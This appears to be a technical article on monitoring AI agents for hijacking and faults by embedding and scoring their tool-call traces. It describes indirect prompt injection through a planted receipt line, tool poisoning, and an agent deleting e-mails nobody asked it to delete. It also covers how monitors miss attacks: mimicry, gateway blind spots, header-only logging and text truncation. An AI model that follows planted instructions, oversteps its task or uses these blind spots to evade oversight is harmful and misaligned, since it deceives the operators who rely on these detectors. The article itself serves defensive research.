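# Detecting abnormal AI agent behaviour from learned representations of tool-call sequences

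## What is a tool-call trace, and what makes one abnormal?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a task by taking actions. Most of these actions are requests to outside software, such as a mailbox, a file store or a database. Each request is a tool call, and the ordered record of the tool calls in one session is a trace. An agent affects the outside world only through its tools, so the trace is a natural place to look for signs that something has gone wrong. Detectors built on this idea compare a new trace with a stored model of the agent's usual behaviour. Many of them first convert the trace into an embedding, a vector of numbers that lies close to the vectors of similar inputs.

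An agent works in a loop. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, a paper on one such detector, describe the loop as a policy. At step $t$ the agent has a goal $G$, a set of tools $\mathcal{T}$ and a history $h_t = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$ of its past actions and what came back from each. From these it picks the next action:

$$a_t = \pi(h_t, G, \mathcal{T}).$$

Tool responses are part of the agent's input, so an agent that opens a surprising e-mail at step two may change what it does at step three. This adaptability makes agents useful, but it also lets outsiders steer them.

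In this invented example, a company's staff use an AI agent as an expense assistant. When an employee asks it to file a claim, the agent searches the mailbox for the receipt, opens the message, reads the attached file, creates an expense report and mails it to the employee's manager. Two other traces depart from this routine.

| Trace | Tool calls, in order | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | search_mail, read_mail, read_file, create_report, send_mail | nothing; the report goes to the manager |
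| A | search_mail, read_mail, read_file, send_mail | no report; the file itself goes out |
| B | search_mail, read_mail, read_file, create_report, send_mail | the recipient is an outside address |

### What a call contains and where a monitor can record it

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) defines a trace as a sequence $\tau = (s_1, \ldots, s_m)$, where each step $s_t = (a_t, u_t, o_t)$ contains a tool call's name, arguments and returned response. In the assistant's last call, the name is send_mail, the arguments are the recipient, subject and attachment, and the response is a short confirmation. Metadata features include tool names, counts and lengths, but not the text of arguments or responses. Content features come from that text. Trace A differs from the routine in its metadata. Trace B has the usual tool names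 in the usual order, but the content of one argument has changed.

Developers can wire a model to each tool separately, but many now use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In MCP, the host is the AI application, and servers are programs that offer tools (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture overview*). The host creates a client for each server to hold the connection. The client requests the server's list of tools and receives a name, a description and an argument format for each. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result, usually text. If a call runs but fails, for example because of an invalid date, the result includes an error flag and an explanation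 so that the model can correct the call and try again, which means that normal traces can contain repeated calls.

A monitor can sit in several places along this route, and its position determines what it records. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients log tool usage for audit, which puts the record inside the host. Liu and colleagues instead collect traces at a gateway, a relay between the agent and its tools, and extract each tool's input and output and the order of the calls from the network logs. This method doesn't require the agent's prompts or private reasoning, which an operator often cannot obtain. However, a network gateway misses calls to servers that run on the same machine as the host and exchange messages with it directly. The narrowest record is a single server's own log. If the expense assistant's mail tools run on one server and its file and report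 tools on others, the mail server's log of trace A contains only search_mail, read_mail, send_mail, the same sequence as for a normal claim.

The release announcement for the protocol's 28 July 2026 version describes two changes that affect monitoring (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Requests sent over HTTP must now carry the tool's name in a header, which makes tool names easier to collect because a gateway can read them without opening the message body. The new version also drops the session identifier, so each request stands alone. This makes whole traces harder to assemble, since whoever runs the monitor needs another way to group calls by session. Tools that need to keep state between calls can return a reference string, which the model passes back as an argument, but that link is then part of the message content.

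Tool names are unique only within one server, so a gateway that merges two servers, each with a tool named `search`, must add a prefix to keep the two tools distinct. A server may mark individual arguments for copying into headers, but the specification advises against this for personal data. The one value that changed in trace B is an e-mail address, which is usually personal data, so a monitor that reads only headers probably won't receive it.

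### Scores, thresholds and grades

The baseline is the stored model of normal behaviour. A detector compares a trace with the baseline and returns an anomaly score $f(\tau)$, which is higher the less the trace resembles the baseline. The detector flags every trace for which $f(\tau) \geq \theta$, where $\theta$ is a threshold that someone has to choose.

Suppose a company audits 1,000 finished sessions, 20 of which an attacker had taken over. The detector flags 16 of those 20 and also 49 of the 980 benign ones. Its recall, the share of bad traces that it flags, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of benign traces that it flags, is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged traces that are bad, is 16 out of 65, or about 25%. About three in four of the alerts an analyst reads are therefore false, even though the detector flags only one benign session in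 twenty. Lowering the threshold for flagging a trace catches more bad traces but also raises more false alerts, and raising it does the reverse.

Papers often summarise a detector's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad trace scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC is convenient for ranking detectors, but an analyst can't use it to work out how many of tomorrow's alerts will be false.

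### What people want such a detector to find

All of these figures depend on someone's decision about which traces are bad, and the definition of "bad" varies across published work.

Sometimes the abnormality to detect is a faulty plan. Liu and colleagues use the example of a clinic agent that takes a patient's complaint and recommends a department. The agent normally looks up symptom keywords and analyses the description first, so a trace that starts with the recommendation is out of order. The calls can also follow a familiar order but lead to a recommendation that doesn't fit the complaint, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. Both mistakes can happen without an attacker. For example, a tool that mistakenly returns "psychiatry" for a cough can cause errors in the rest of the session. Trace A could be this kind of fault if the model forgot the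 report.

In a hijacked session, planted instructions have turned the agent to somebody else's goal. The usual method is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that a tool will return, and the model reads them along with everything else. For example, a receipt might contain a line in white type telling the assistant to send the report to an outside address, which results in trace B. Attackers can also poison a tool by changing its description or behaviour so that it misleads any agent that uses it. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) considers attacks that replace a call's arguments, such as a file path, and attacks in which a compromised server falsifies its responses, for instance by returning "false" when a safety check came out "true". In the study's main benchmark, 81.9% of the attacks do both at once,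 but this figure reflects the benchmark's design and may not match what real attackers do.

The case for examining traces is strongest for hijacked sessions because, as Abbasi and colleagues note, a hijacked agent has to act through its tools. One exception is an attack whose only effect is a misleading answer to the user. The trace then contains no suspicious action that follows the attack, and at most the planted text inside a tool response.

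An agent can also exceed its instructions with no outsider involved. Suppose the expense assistant files the claim correctly and then deletes the original e-mails, which nobody asked it to do. Liu and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a user asks an agent for something beyond its intended purpose, such as running administrative commands. Overreach is hard to detect because it depends on permission. The same deletion would be appropriate if the employee had requested it. A trace recorded at a gateway may not contain the employee's request, so the detector has to rely on what employees usually request, which is only a rough substitute.

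Test data can fail to separate these targets clearly. AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against instructions planted in their tools' output, includes some attacks that aim only to stop the agent from finishing its task. Abbasi and colleagues point out that it labels a run under such an attack as compromised if and only if the user's task was left undone. A run that failed for an unrelated reason would get the same label.

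An anomaly score measures how unusual a trace is relative to the baseline, and does not directly measure any of these things. An employee who files a claim in an unfamiliar currency may produce an unusual but harmless trace. Trace B is harmful, but a detector that reads only tool names would score it as entirely ordinary. Anomaly detection works to the extent that the harmful traces are also the unusual ones, which depends on the agent, the attack and the part of the trace that the detector reads.

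### Sliding windows, from Unix programs to agents

The assumption that an intruder's activity will look abnormal is thirty years old. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) wanted a computer to distinguish its own normal activity from an intruder's, much as an immune system distinguishes the body's molecules from foreign ones. They recorded system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system to open a file, read from it or start another process. They kept the order of the calls but left out the arguments.

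They first slid a short window along each normal recording and noted which call followed which one place later, two places later and so on. To score a new recording, they counted the pairs missing from the normal database. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, all members of the original team, soon replaced the pairs with whole windows. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), they stored every distinct window of a fixed length that occurred in normal runs and counted the windows in a new recording that were not among them.

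The whole-window version is easy to carry out by hand. With windows of three, the expense assistant's normal trace yields this baseline:

1. search_mail, read_mail, read_file
2. read_mail, read_file, create_report
3. read_file, create_report, send_mail

Trace A has four calls, which form two windows of three calls each. The first window is in the baseline but the second (read_mail, read_file, send_mail) is not, so half of the trace's windows are new. The 1996 pair method, with the same window length, finds two unfamiliar pairs out of five. Hofmeyr and colleagues also measured the distance between a new window and the nearest stored one by counting the positions where they differ. Here the distance is one, because the new window has send_mail where the stored window has create_report. Trace B has three windows, all in the baseline, so its score is zero.

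Suppose an employee files a claim with two receipts, so the assistant calls read_file twice in a row. This trace has four windows, and two of them are new: (read_mail, read_file, read_file) and (read_file, read_file, create_report). Half of its windows are therefore unfamiliar, the same share as in trace A. If A and B count as bad and the one-receipt and two-receipt claims as benign, the AUROC over the four possible pairings is 0.5, no better than guessing. A baseline built from a single trace is unrealistically small, and a few weeks of real claims would soon add the windows that a second receipt produces. But more normal data would not help detect trace B, because it can only add windows to the baseline, and B's windows are already there.

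Forrest and colleagues got much better results with real programs. They tested mainly sendmail, a Unix mail program, and built its baseline from 112 artificial messages that produced more than 1.5 million system calls. Nearly all the variety appeared within about the first 3,000 calls of a run, and with a window of six the baseline needed only about 1,500 entries. Attacks stood out to varying degrees. With a window of eleven, one successful intrusion produced 5.2% unfamiliar pairs, while another, which abused an old mail alias to overwrite files, produced only 0.3%.

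The same experiments show that unusual behaviour is not always malicious. A forwarding loop, in which two accounts were set to forward mail to each other, produced 2.3% unfamiliar pairs, well above the figure for the alias attack, although it involved no intruder. Hofmeyr and colleagues were content to detect such cases. They distinguished normal behaviour from legal behaviour, meaning anything the program's code permits, and argued that a program which runs out of disk space and takes a rarely used error path is behaving legally but still deserves attention. They also wanted to catch failed break-ins, as a warning. That is a sensible goal for a system administrator, but it means that an alert shows where to look and gives little information about the cause.

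The 1996 paper says its method would probably miss an intruder who grabs a file in the brief moment before a program restricts access to it, because the program itself makes only its normal calls. The method would probably also miss someone using a stolen account. Trace B is a similar case, and an attacker who knows the baseline can try to produce such traces, a tactic known as mimicry.

Forrest and colleagues reasoned that short windows worked because the code of most programs is static and system calls occur at fixed places in it. Branches and function calls change the order of the longer sequence, but the order within a handful of calls stays much the same. An intruder who swaps in new code, or forces the program into an unusual error state, is likely to produce windows that did not occur in any normal run.

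The code that runs an agent's loop is fixed, but the model chooses each tool call based on the goal and what the previous tools returned. In the clinic example of Liu and colleagues, a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may consult them in either order. Both traces are correct, but a window baseline built from traces in only one order will flag the other. We therefore have to measure how much an agent's sequences vary in practice, whereas for the Unix detector, the program's own code kept the variation small.

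## How is a sequence of tool calls turned into a vector?

A baseline of stored windows treats every substitution alike. Replacing `create_report` with `delete_mail` changes one position in a window, and so does replacing it with a harmless `create_draft`. Vectors allow finer comparisons because a detector can measure the distance between two traces. Every trace's vector must have the same number of coordinates, however many calls the agent made, so the encoding loses some information. The encodings below differ mainly in what they discard.

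### Counts and behavioural features

The simplest vector has one coordinate per tool, equal to the number of times the agent called that tool. The table shows the expense assistant's traces encoded this way, with the tools in the order search_mail, read_mail, read_file, create_report, send_mail. The other columns contain features discussed below.

| Trace | Tool counts | Length | Diversity | Repeats | Write-like share | Letter code |
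|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | X-X-X-E-E |
| Two receipts | (1, 1, 2, 1, 1) | 6 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.17 | X-X-X-X-E-E |
| A (no report) | (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | X-X-X-E |
| B (outside recipient) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | X-X-X-E-E |

The harmless claim with two receipts and the faulty trace A are both at distance 1 from the normal trace, and B is at distance 0. Counting also discards order, so a trace in which the agent mails the report before creating it would also have the same vector as the normal trace.

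*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) computes a longer, hand-designed vector over a sliding window of 20 calls. For $|\mathcal{T}|$ tools it has $2|\mathcal{T}| + 7$ coordinates: each tool's share of the calls, the entropy of each tool's arguments, four statistics on the time between calls, and three on how well recent calls matched a plan drawn from the user's request. Entropy measures how varied the arguments are. Suppose the window covers four claims by one employee. If all four reports go to the same manager, the entropy of the recipient is 0 bits. If an attack sends one of them to an outside address, it rises to 0.81 bits. But an employee who has two managers and sends two reports to each produces 1 bit, more than the attack, because entropy doesn't depend on which addresses are used. Statistics like these also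 need a fair number of calls. Shavit considers AgentDojo's runs of three to five calls too short for behavioural modelling and joins 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls.

Other features describe a trace without naming any tool. Abbasi and colleagues use ten: the number of calls, the number of distinct tools, diversity (distinct tools divided by calls), immediate repeats, the count and share of calls to tools with write-like names, and the maximum and mean of both the number of arguments and the response length. These features carry over to an agent with entirely different tools, but the write-like ones depend on a list of fourteen keywords such as "send" and "delete". Abbasi and colleagues had an AI assistant mark which tools change something in AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic traces. About 96% of the tools that matched a keyword were marked, but the keywords caught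 only 44% of all marked tools. In the table, only send_mail counts as write-like, and adding "create" to the list would double the normal trace's share of write-like calls.

For trace B, only the response lengths can differ from normal, because the line hidden in the receipt makes it longer. A hotel bill with many items would have the same effect.

### A four-letter code

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) sorts every call into one of four kinds of action: X for exploring, E for executing, P for planning and V for verifying. A program assigns the letters by rules in a fixed order of priority. A call gets V if it reads something the agent recently wrote, retries the same tool straight after an error, or runs a test after a write. Reads and searches of new material get X, and the remaining tool calls get E. Tool calls alone don't reliably show planning, so the model has to label its own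 planning turns. A monitor that only records calls at a gateway therefore can't assign P.

The normal expense trace becomes X-X-X-E-E. If the assistant opened the finished report to check it before mailing it, the code would be X-X-X-E-V-E, so read_file can get different letters depending on what came before it. But create_report and send_mail share a letter, so the code is the same whether the assistant writes a report or sends one to a stranger.

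From the letters, Deng computes eight features, including the length of the current run of X, how often adjacent letters differ and the longest run of E. He also estimates a transition matrix, a table of how often each letter follows each other letter:

$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{\text{number of times } b \text{ follows } a}{\text{number of times any letter follows } a}.$$

In the normal trace, X is followed twice by X and once by E, so $p(X \mid X) = 2/3$. With four letters, there are 16 such probabilities, however long the trace is.

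Deng applied the code to 347 traces from DunCrew, an agent system that handled everyday tasks such as programming and web search over eight days. Exploring made up 46.6% of the letters and verifying only 3.3%. After an E, the next letter was V just 2.1% of the time. The pattern P-X-P, in which the agent plans, looks something up and plans again, occurred in 42 traces, of which 83.3% succeeded, compared with 92.5% of all traces. It was the only three-letter pattern with a statistically significant link to failure at the 5% level, but testing dozens of patterns at that level can easily produce one such result by chance. The share of P in a trace correlated most strongly with success, at $r = -0.256$, which accounts for less than 7% of the variation in outcomes. Deng doesn't conclude that planning causes failure, and an agent may well plan more because its task is already going badly.

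On the fifth day, Deng switched on Governor, a program that adds a warning to the model's context when the letters match a risky pattern. The 347 traces therefore include 101 from before the change and 246 from after it. The success rate rose from 88.1% to 94.3%, but Deng did not assign tasks at random, so a change in the tasks could explain some of the rise.

As a check on a second system, Deng coded 2,000 public traces of SWE-agent, which repairs software. In runs that solved the problem, 54.2% of edits were followed directly by a V, against 28.1% in runs that didn't. But the mapping also counts the command that submits the finished work as a V, so part of the gap may reflect how runs end rather than how carefully the agent tests.

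The code has so far worked poorly for anomaly detection. Deng's best detector on the eight features reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.17 at finding the 26 failed tasks among the 347. Flagging every trace would have scored 0.14. Deng attributes the result to the small number of failures and estimates that a reliable detector needs more than a thousand traces.

### Learned vectors and sentence embeddings

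We can write a single call as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its tool's coordinate and 0 everywhere else. The vectors for any two different tools are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so search_mail is as far from read_mail as from send_mail. A neural network can instead store a short vector of numbers for each tool. Training changes these numbers, and tools that play similar parts in the training task tend to end up with vectors that are close together. The sequence detector of Abbasi and colleagues uses 32 numbers per tool. Trace B has the same tool names in the same order as the normal trace, so it gets the same sequence of vectors.

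One way to include the arguments that takes little computation is to add a hash, a number that a fixed scrambling procedure computes from them. Zavrak adds a hash, scaled to between 0 and 1, and the length of the response to the one-hot tool name. The recipient in trace B changes the hash, but so does the amount on every ordinary claim. The size of the change is also meaningless, since correcting a typo can change the hash more than a stranger's address does.

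Sentence encoders preserve more of the meaning. These are language models trained to place passages with similar meanings close together. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, write each step as one string containing the tool name, the agent's stated thought, the arguments and the response. An encoder turns the string into 768 numbers. Without the thought, the expense assistant's last step might read:

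`TOOL: send_mail | ARGS: {"to": "manager@company.example", "attachment": "report-118"} | OBS: sent`

One address in this string is different in trace B, so the vector changes, but it may not move far because most of the string is the same. Zavrak similarly points out that replacing a file path may shift the embedding by no more than normal variation does.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain add four numbers about the addresses and links in a call's arguments, including whether an e-mail address is outside the user's known contacts. They argue that the text of a step can't settle whether forwarding a document is routine, because that depends on the recipient. In one of their banking traces, a fee lookup returns a planted instruction, and all four numbers stay at zero because the agent hasn't acted on it yet. At the next step the agent adds the attacker's address as a beneficiary, and the numbers become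 (1, 1, 0.33, 0). Checking addresses against known contacts would also expose trace B if the monitor has a contact list, which isn't part of the trace.

Zavrak embeds arguments and responses separately so that a long response doesn't outweigh a short argument. It uses a smaller encoder that produces 384 numbers for each. The method cuts each text off at 512 characters, so a line planted beyond that point in a receipt never reaches the encoder, although the address it supplies may still appear in a later call's arguments.

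### From step vectors to one trace vector

Mean pooling averages the step vectors $x_1, \ldots, x_n$:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t.$$

Averaging the step vectors discards their order and dilutes a single odd step. If one step vector in a trace of $n$ calls changes by $d$, the mean changes by $d/n$. For example, suppose a trace has ten calls whose step vectors all have length 1, and one is replaced by a quite dissimilar vector of the same length, whose cosine with the original is 0.2. The distance between the two vectors is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.2} \approx 1.26$, but the trace vector moves by only about 0.13.

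Whether a shift of 0.13 is noticeable depends on how much benign traces vary. If every step of a benign trace varies independently by a typical distance $e$, the mean varies by about $e/\sqrt{n}$. The shift caused by the odd step, $d/n$, exceeds this variation only if $d > e\sqrt{n}$. With ten calls and $d = 1.26$, $e$ must be below 0.4, and this limit falls as traces get longer. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) attributes the weak results of standard outlier detectors on averaged step embeddings to this dilution.

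Max pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate across all steps. It therefore preserves an odd step's unusually large values but misses an odd step whose values are all moderate. Longer traces also tend to have larger maxima because they contain more steps. Zavrak joins the mean and the maximum into one vector, which retains more information but still ignores order.

A recurrent network reads the steps in order and updates a running summary:

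$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The last summary, $h_n$, serves as the trace vector. It can reflect the order of the calls, so mailing the report before creating it can produce a different vector. Abbasi and colleagues use a gated recurrent unit (GRU), in which learned gates control how much of the old summary to keep at each step. Their network reads at most the last 16 calls and summarises them in 64 numbers. The weakness is that a fixed-size summary has to hold everything that matters from a trace of any length. Advani reports lower precision on traces of more than ten steps and attributes it to this bottleneck.

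A transformer lets each step draw directly on all the others. DriftNet first adds a position code to each step vector, since without one the network would ignore order. It then computes a weight for every pair of steps,

$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{r} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_h})},$$

where $q_t$ and $k_s$ are learned linear functions of the two steps' vectors and $d_h$ is their dimension, here 64. The new vector for step $t$ is a weighted sum over all steps with these weights, followed by further processing. In trace B, the step that sends the mail can thus take in information from the receipt that contained the planted line. DriftNet averages the steps only at the end. By then one odd step may have changed all the other vectors, so the $d/n$ rule no longer limits its effect on the result. The traces it trained on have 3 to 11 steps, and so provide no evidence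 about sessions with hundreds.

### Traces as graphs

Zavrak represents a trace as a graph in which every call is a node. Sequential edges connect consecutive calls, and data-flow edges connect an earlier call to a later one when part of the earlier call's response reappears in the later call's arguments. The program checks the arguments for the first 50 characters of the response, or for any word longer than four characters among its first five. It skips responses of more than 1,000 characters to avoid accidental matches.

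For the expense assistant, a message number returned by search_mail might reappear in the call to read_mail, and a report number returned by create_report might reappear in the call to send_mail. The most revealing edge in trace B would run from the receipt to the outgoing mail, because the outside address came from the receipt. But if the planted line is at the bottom of the receipt, the address is not among the first five words, so the program draws no edge.

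A graph neural network then updates every node from its neighbours, a procedure known as message passing. In GraphSAGE, one of the networks that Zavrak tested, a common form of one round is

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W_1 h_i^{(l)} + W_2\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} h_j^{(l)}\right),$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of call $i$ after $l$ rounds, $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function.

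In a small example, each call has one number, all edges are sequential, both weights are 0.5 and $\sigma$ is omitted. send_mail starts at 1 and the other four calls start at 0. After one round, send_mail has 0.5 and create_report has 0.25. After two rounds, they have 0.375 and 0.25, read_file has 0.0625, and the two mail-reading calls at the start still have 0. Zavrak uses two rounds, so each call's vector reflects calls up to two edges away. Data-flow edges can bring calls that are far apart in the sequence within that range. Mean and max pooling then turn the node vectors into one trace vector.

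All edges in this design run both ways, so a trace and its reverse have the same sequential edges. In Zavrak's tests, message passing improved little on pooling the same content features without a graph.

*SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the direction of each edge and labels its type, such as time order, data flow or delegation from one agent to another. It trains two graph networks. One takes as input what each step was (the agent's role, the kind of action, the tool and whether it succeeded), and the other takes each step's position in the graph, such as its number of connections. Neither receives the text of the arguments, so Trace B would differ from normal only if the graph recorded that the address had come from the receipt.

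### Training objectives

The architecture determines what a trace vector can express, but the training objective determines which traces end up close together.

In reconstruction, the network compresses a trace into a short vector and then tries to rebuild the original steps from it. Training reduces the average squared error,

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2,$$

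where $\hat{x}_t$ is the rebuilt step. Traces with similar steps in a similar order get similar vectors, and details that cost little error tend to disappear. The outside address in trace B may be one of them, since replacing it with the usual address changes the step's embedding only slightly.

Next-step prediction trains a model to assign a high probability to whatever the agent does next:

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} \log p(s_t \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}).$$

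Two histories count as similar if the same continuations are likely to follow them. Deng's transition matrix is a very small model of this kind that looks back only one letter. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a higher value means a more surprising trace. With Deng's published transition rates, the normal expense trace has a perplexity of 2.1 and trace A has 2.4. The careful trace, in which the assistant checks the report before mailing it, has 5.0 because the agent in Deng's data rarely went from E to V. Yet all 20 of Deng's tasks with this transition succeeded. Across all his tasks, perplexity did not differ significantly between successes and failures.

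Contrastive learning specifies directly which traces should be close. Zhang and colleagues make an altered but still acceptable copy of each benign trace in a training batch, and train the network to place the two together and everything else further away. For $B$ traces with vectors $h_i$ and copies $h_i^+$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i, h_i^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i, h_i^+)/\tau) + \sum_{g \in Q_i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i, g)/\tau)},$$

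where sim is the cosine, $Q_i$ is the set of vectors that should lie further away, and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how strongly the nearest of them count. With $\tau = 0.5$, suppose a copy has similarity 0.9 and two unwanted neighbours have 0.8 and 0.2. The loss for this trace is 0.73. Pushing the closer neighbour down to 0.2 reduces it to 0.40, so training gains most by moving the neighbours that are hardest to distinguish.

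The acceptable copies come from edits such as reordering independent steps, substituting an equivalent tool or cutting the trace short. The set $Q_i$ contains copies of the other traces in the batch and versions of the same trace that each break one rule through the smallest possible edit. Some of these edits take an input from an unexpected source, as when the recipient's address comes from the receipt (trace B). Others remove a link between dependent steps, much as in trace A. The network never trains on a real attack, but its designers chose in advance which departures should matter. When Zhang and colleagues removed the rule-breaking versions, the false-positive rate rose by about half and recall fell only modestly.

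Using other traces as negatives suits an agent with many different tasks. The expense assistant does nearly the same thing every day, so most of the other traces in a batch would come from equally good claims, and the loss would push them apart for no good reason.

Zavrak tried a more generic version, which makes the two copies of a trace by randomly hiding 20% of the node features and dropping 20% of the edges. This pre-training did not reduce the need for labelled examples. On RAS-Eval, the study's main benchmark, a pre-trained network given 10% of the labels reached an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.800 without pre-training. With all the labels, the two were almost equal. Pre-training may not have helped because random hiding trains the network to disregard small changes in content, such as a replaced argument.

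With enough labelled attacks, developers can train the whole network to separate attacked traces from benign ones. Pinjari and Saint-Germain train everything after the sentence encoder this way. The network then gives traces with the same label similar vectors, using whichever cues in the data predict the label.

### Tools that were not in the training data

Suppose the company replaces send_mail with dispatch_mail. The count vector has no coordinate for the new tool, so the vector for a normal claim becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), as if the assistant had never mailed the report. If all the tools are new, every trace becomes the zero vector.

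Zero is not a neutral input. Detectors commonly rescale each coordinate by subtracting its average in the training data, which turns a zero count into a below-average one. Abbasi and colleagues work through the consequence for a logistic regression on tool counts and behavioural features. When no tool is known, the score reduces to

$$g(\tau) = w_B^{\top} z_B(\tau) + (w_A^{\top} c + b),$$

where $z_B$ contains the rescaled behavioural features, $c$ is the constant vector that the zero counts turn into, $w_A$ and $w_B$ are learned weights, and $b$ is a learned constant. The term in brackets is the same for every trace. In their experiments it pushed all of them towards the attack side.

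Their GRU assigns every unfamiliar tool to a single "unknown" row. No training trace contained an unknown tool, so training never adjusted that row, and the network's response to it is largely accidental. A simple remedy is to replace each tool name with "unknown" at random during training, with probability 0.2 in their version, so the network learns to use the remaining information. Deng's code avoids empty inputs by giving an unfamiliar tool an X if its parameters suggest reading and usually an E if they don't.

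A sentence encoder can turn a call to a new tool into a vector just as it does any other call. The vector for dispatch_mail will probably be close to the one for send_mail, because the words and arguments are similar. Even if a tool has an opaque name such as svc_17, the encoder can use its arguments and response. However, a legitimate new tool may lie far from every step in the baseline if it does something the agent has never done before.

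## How does a detector decide that a trace is abnormal?

Once a trace has become a vector $z$, the detector needs a rule that turns $z$ into an anomaly score. Most of the rules below learn from benign traces alone, which a working agent produces every day. Supervised classifiers also need labelled attacks, which are much harder to collect.

### Distance from benign traces

The most direct rule measures how far a new vector lies from the stored benign ones. If $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest benign vector, the nearest-neighbour score is

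$$f(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

With $k = 1$, a single unnoticed attack in the baseline is enough to make similar attacks look normal, while with $k = 5$ it takes five. *TRACE* (2026) uses distance scoring to detect computer intrusions. It trains an encoder on benign graphs of hosts, processes and files, and gives a new graph a higher score the further it lies from the training graphs.

Plain distance treats all coordinates alike, which is why the claim with two receipts and trace A were equally far from the normal trace when encoded as tool counts. A fitted distribution can separate them. From the benign vectors, the detector computes a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

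$$f(z) = (z - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu).$$

Suppose that across benign claims, the number of read_file calls has a standard deviation of 0.5, the number of create_report calls has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two vary independently. A difference of one read_file call from the average adds $(1/0.5)^2 = 4$ to the score, while a difference of one create_report call adds $(1/0.1)^2 = 100$. This score works well for a handful of counts. But for an embedding of 768 numbers, the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate, and it can be inverted only if there are more traces than coordinates.

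A single mean also assumes that benign traces form one group. If the expense assistant books trips as well as filing claims, the mean falls between the two groups, and a strange mixture of both could score lower than an ordinary claim. In Skynet, the graph-based detector with two encoders, Zhang and colleagues therefore use k-means clustering to divide the benign vectors into 150 groups, each with a centre $c_k$. The score is the squared distance to the nearest centre:

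$$f(z) = \min_{1 \leq k \leq 150} \lVert z - c_k \rVert^2.$$

Replacing the 150 centres with one reduced recall from 94.8% to 65.6% at the same false-positive rate of 0.71%. The other changes tested, such as removing the encoder for graph structure, reduced recall by at most 4.2 percentage points. That is less than the 5.4-point gap between two runs of the full system on the same data, so only the effect of using multiple centres clearly exceeds the variation between runs.

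### Boundaries, random cuts and reconstruction

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around most of the benign vectors. Its score is

$$f(z) = \rho - \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert z_i - z \rVert^2\right),$$

where the $z_i$ are benign training vectors and training chooses the weights $\alpha_i \geq 0$ and the offset $\rho$. Most of the weights end up at zero, so only a few training traces determine the boundary. A positive score means that the new trace lies outside it. One setting caps the share of training traces that may fall outside, for example at 5%. Another, $\gamma$, controls how closely the boundary follows the data. If $\gamma$ is too large, each training trace gets its own small island and new benign traces fall between them.

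An isolation forest needs no distances. It picks a random coordinate, cuts the data at a random value between that coordinate's minimum and maximum, and repeats until each trace is alone. Unusual traces tend to separate after fewer cuts. The score is

$$f(z) = 2^{-\bar{h}(z)/c(n)},$$

where $\bar{h}(z)$ is the average number of cuts over many random trees and $c(n)$ is the number to expect with $n$ traces. For 256 traces, $c(n)$ is about 10.2, so a trace that separates after four cuts scores 0.76 and a typical one scores 0.5. This suits features with a plain meaning, since a session with 40 deletions will stand out on the deletion count. In a sentence embedding, the meaning is spread over hundreds of coordinates, and a cut through any one of them may separate very little.

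A detector can also use a network trained to compress and rebuild benign traces, and score each new trace by its reconstruction error. Because the network was trained only on benign traces, it should rebuild abnormal ones badly. But a network with too much capacity may learn to copy almost any input, including an attack. A long or intricate benign trace can also have a high error because the compressed vector cannot hold all its details.

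### Improbable next calls

A sequence model can score a trace call by call. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to computer logs. A log key is the fixed part of a log message, without values such as file names or durations, so it corresponds roughly to a tool name. DeepLog reads the most recent log keys with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network similar to the GRU, and assigns a probability to every possible next key.

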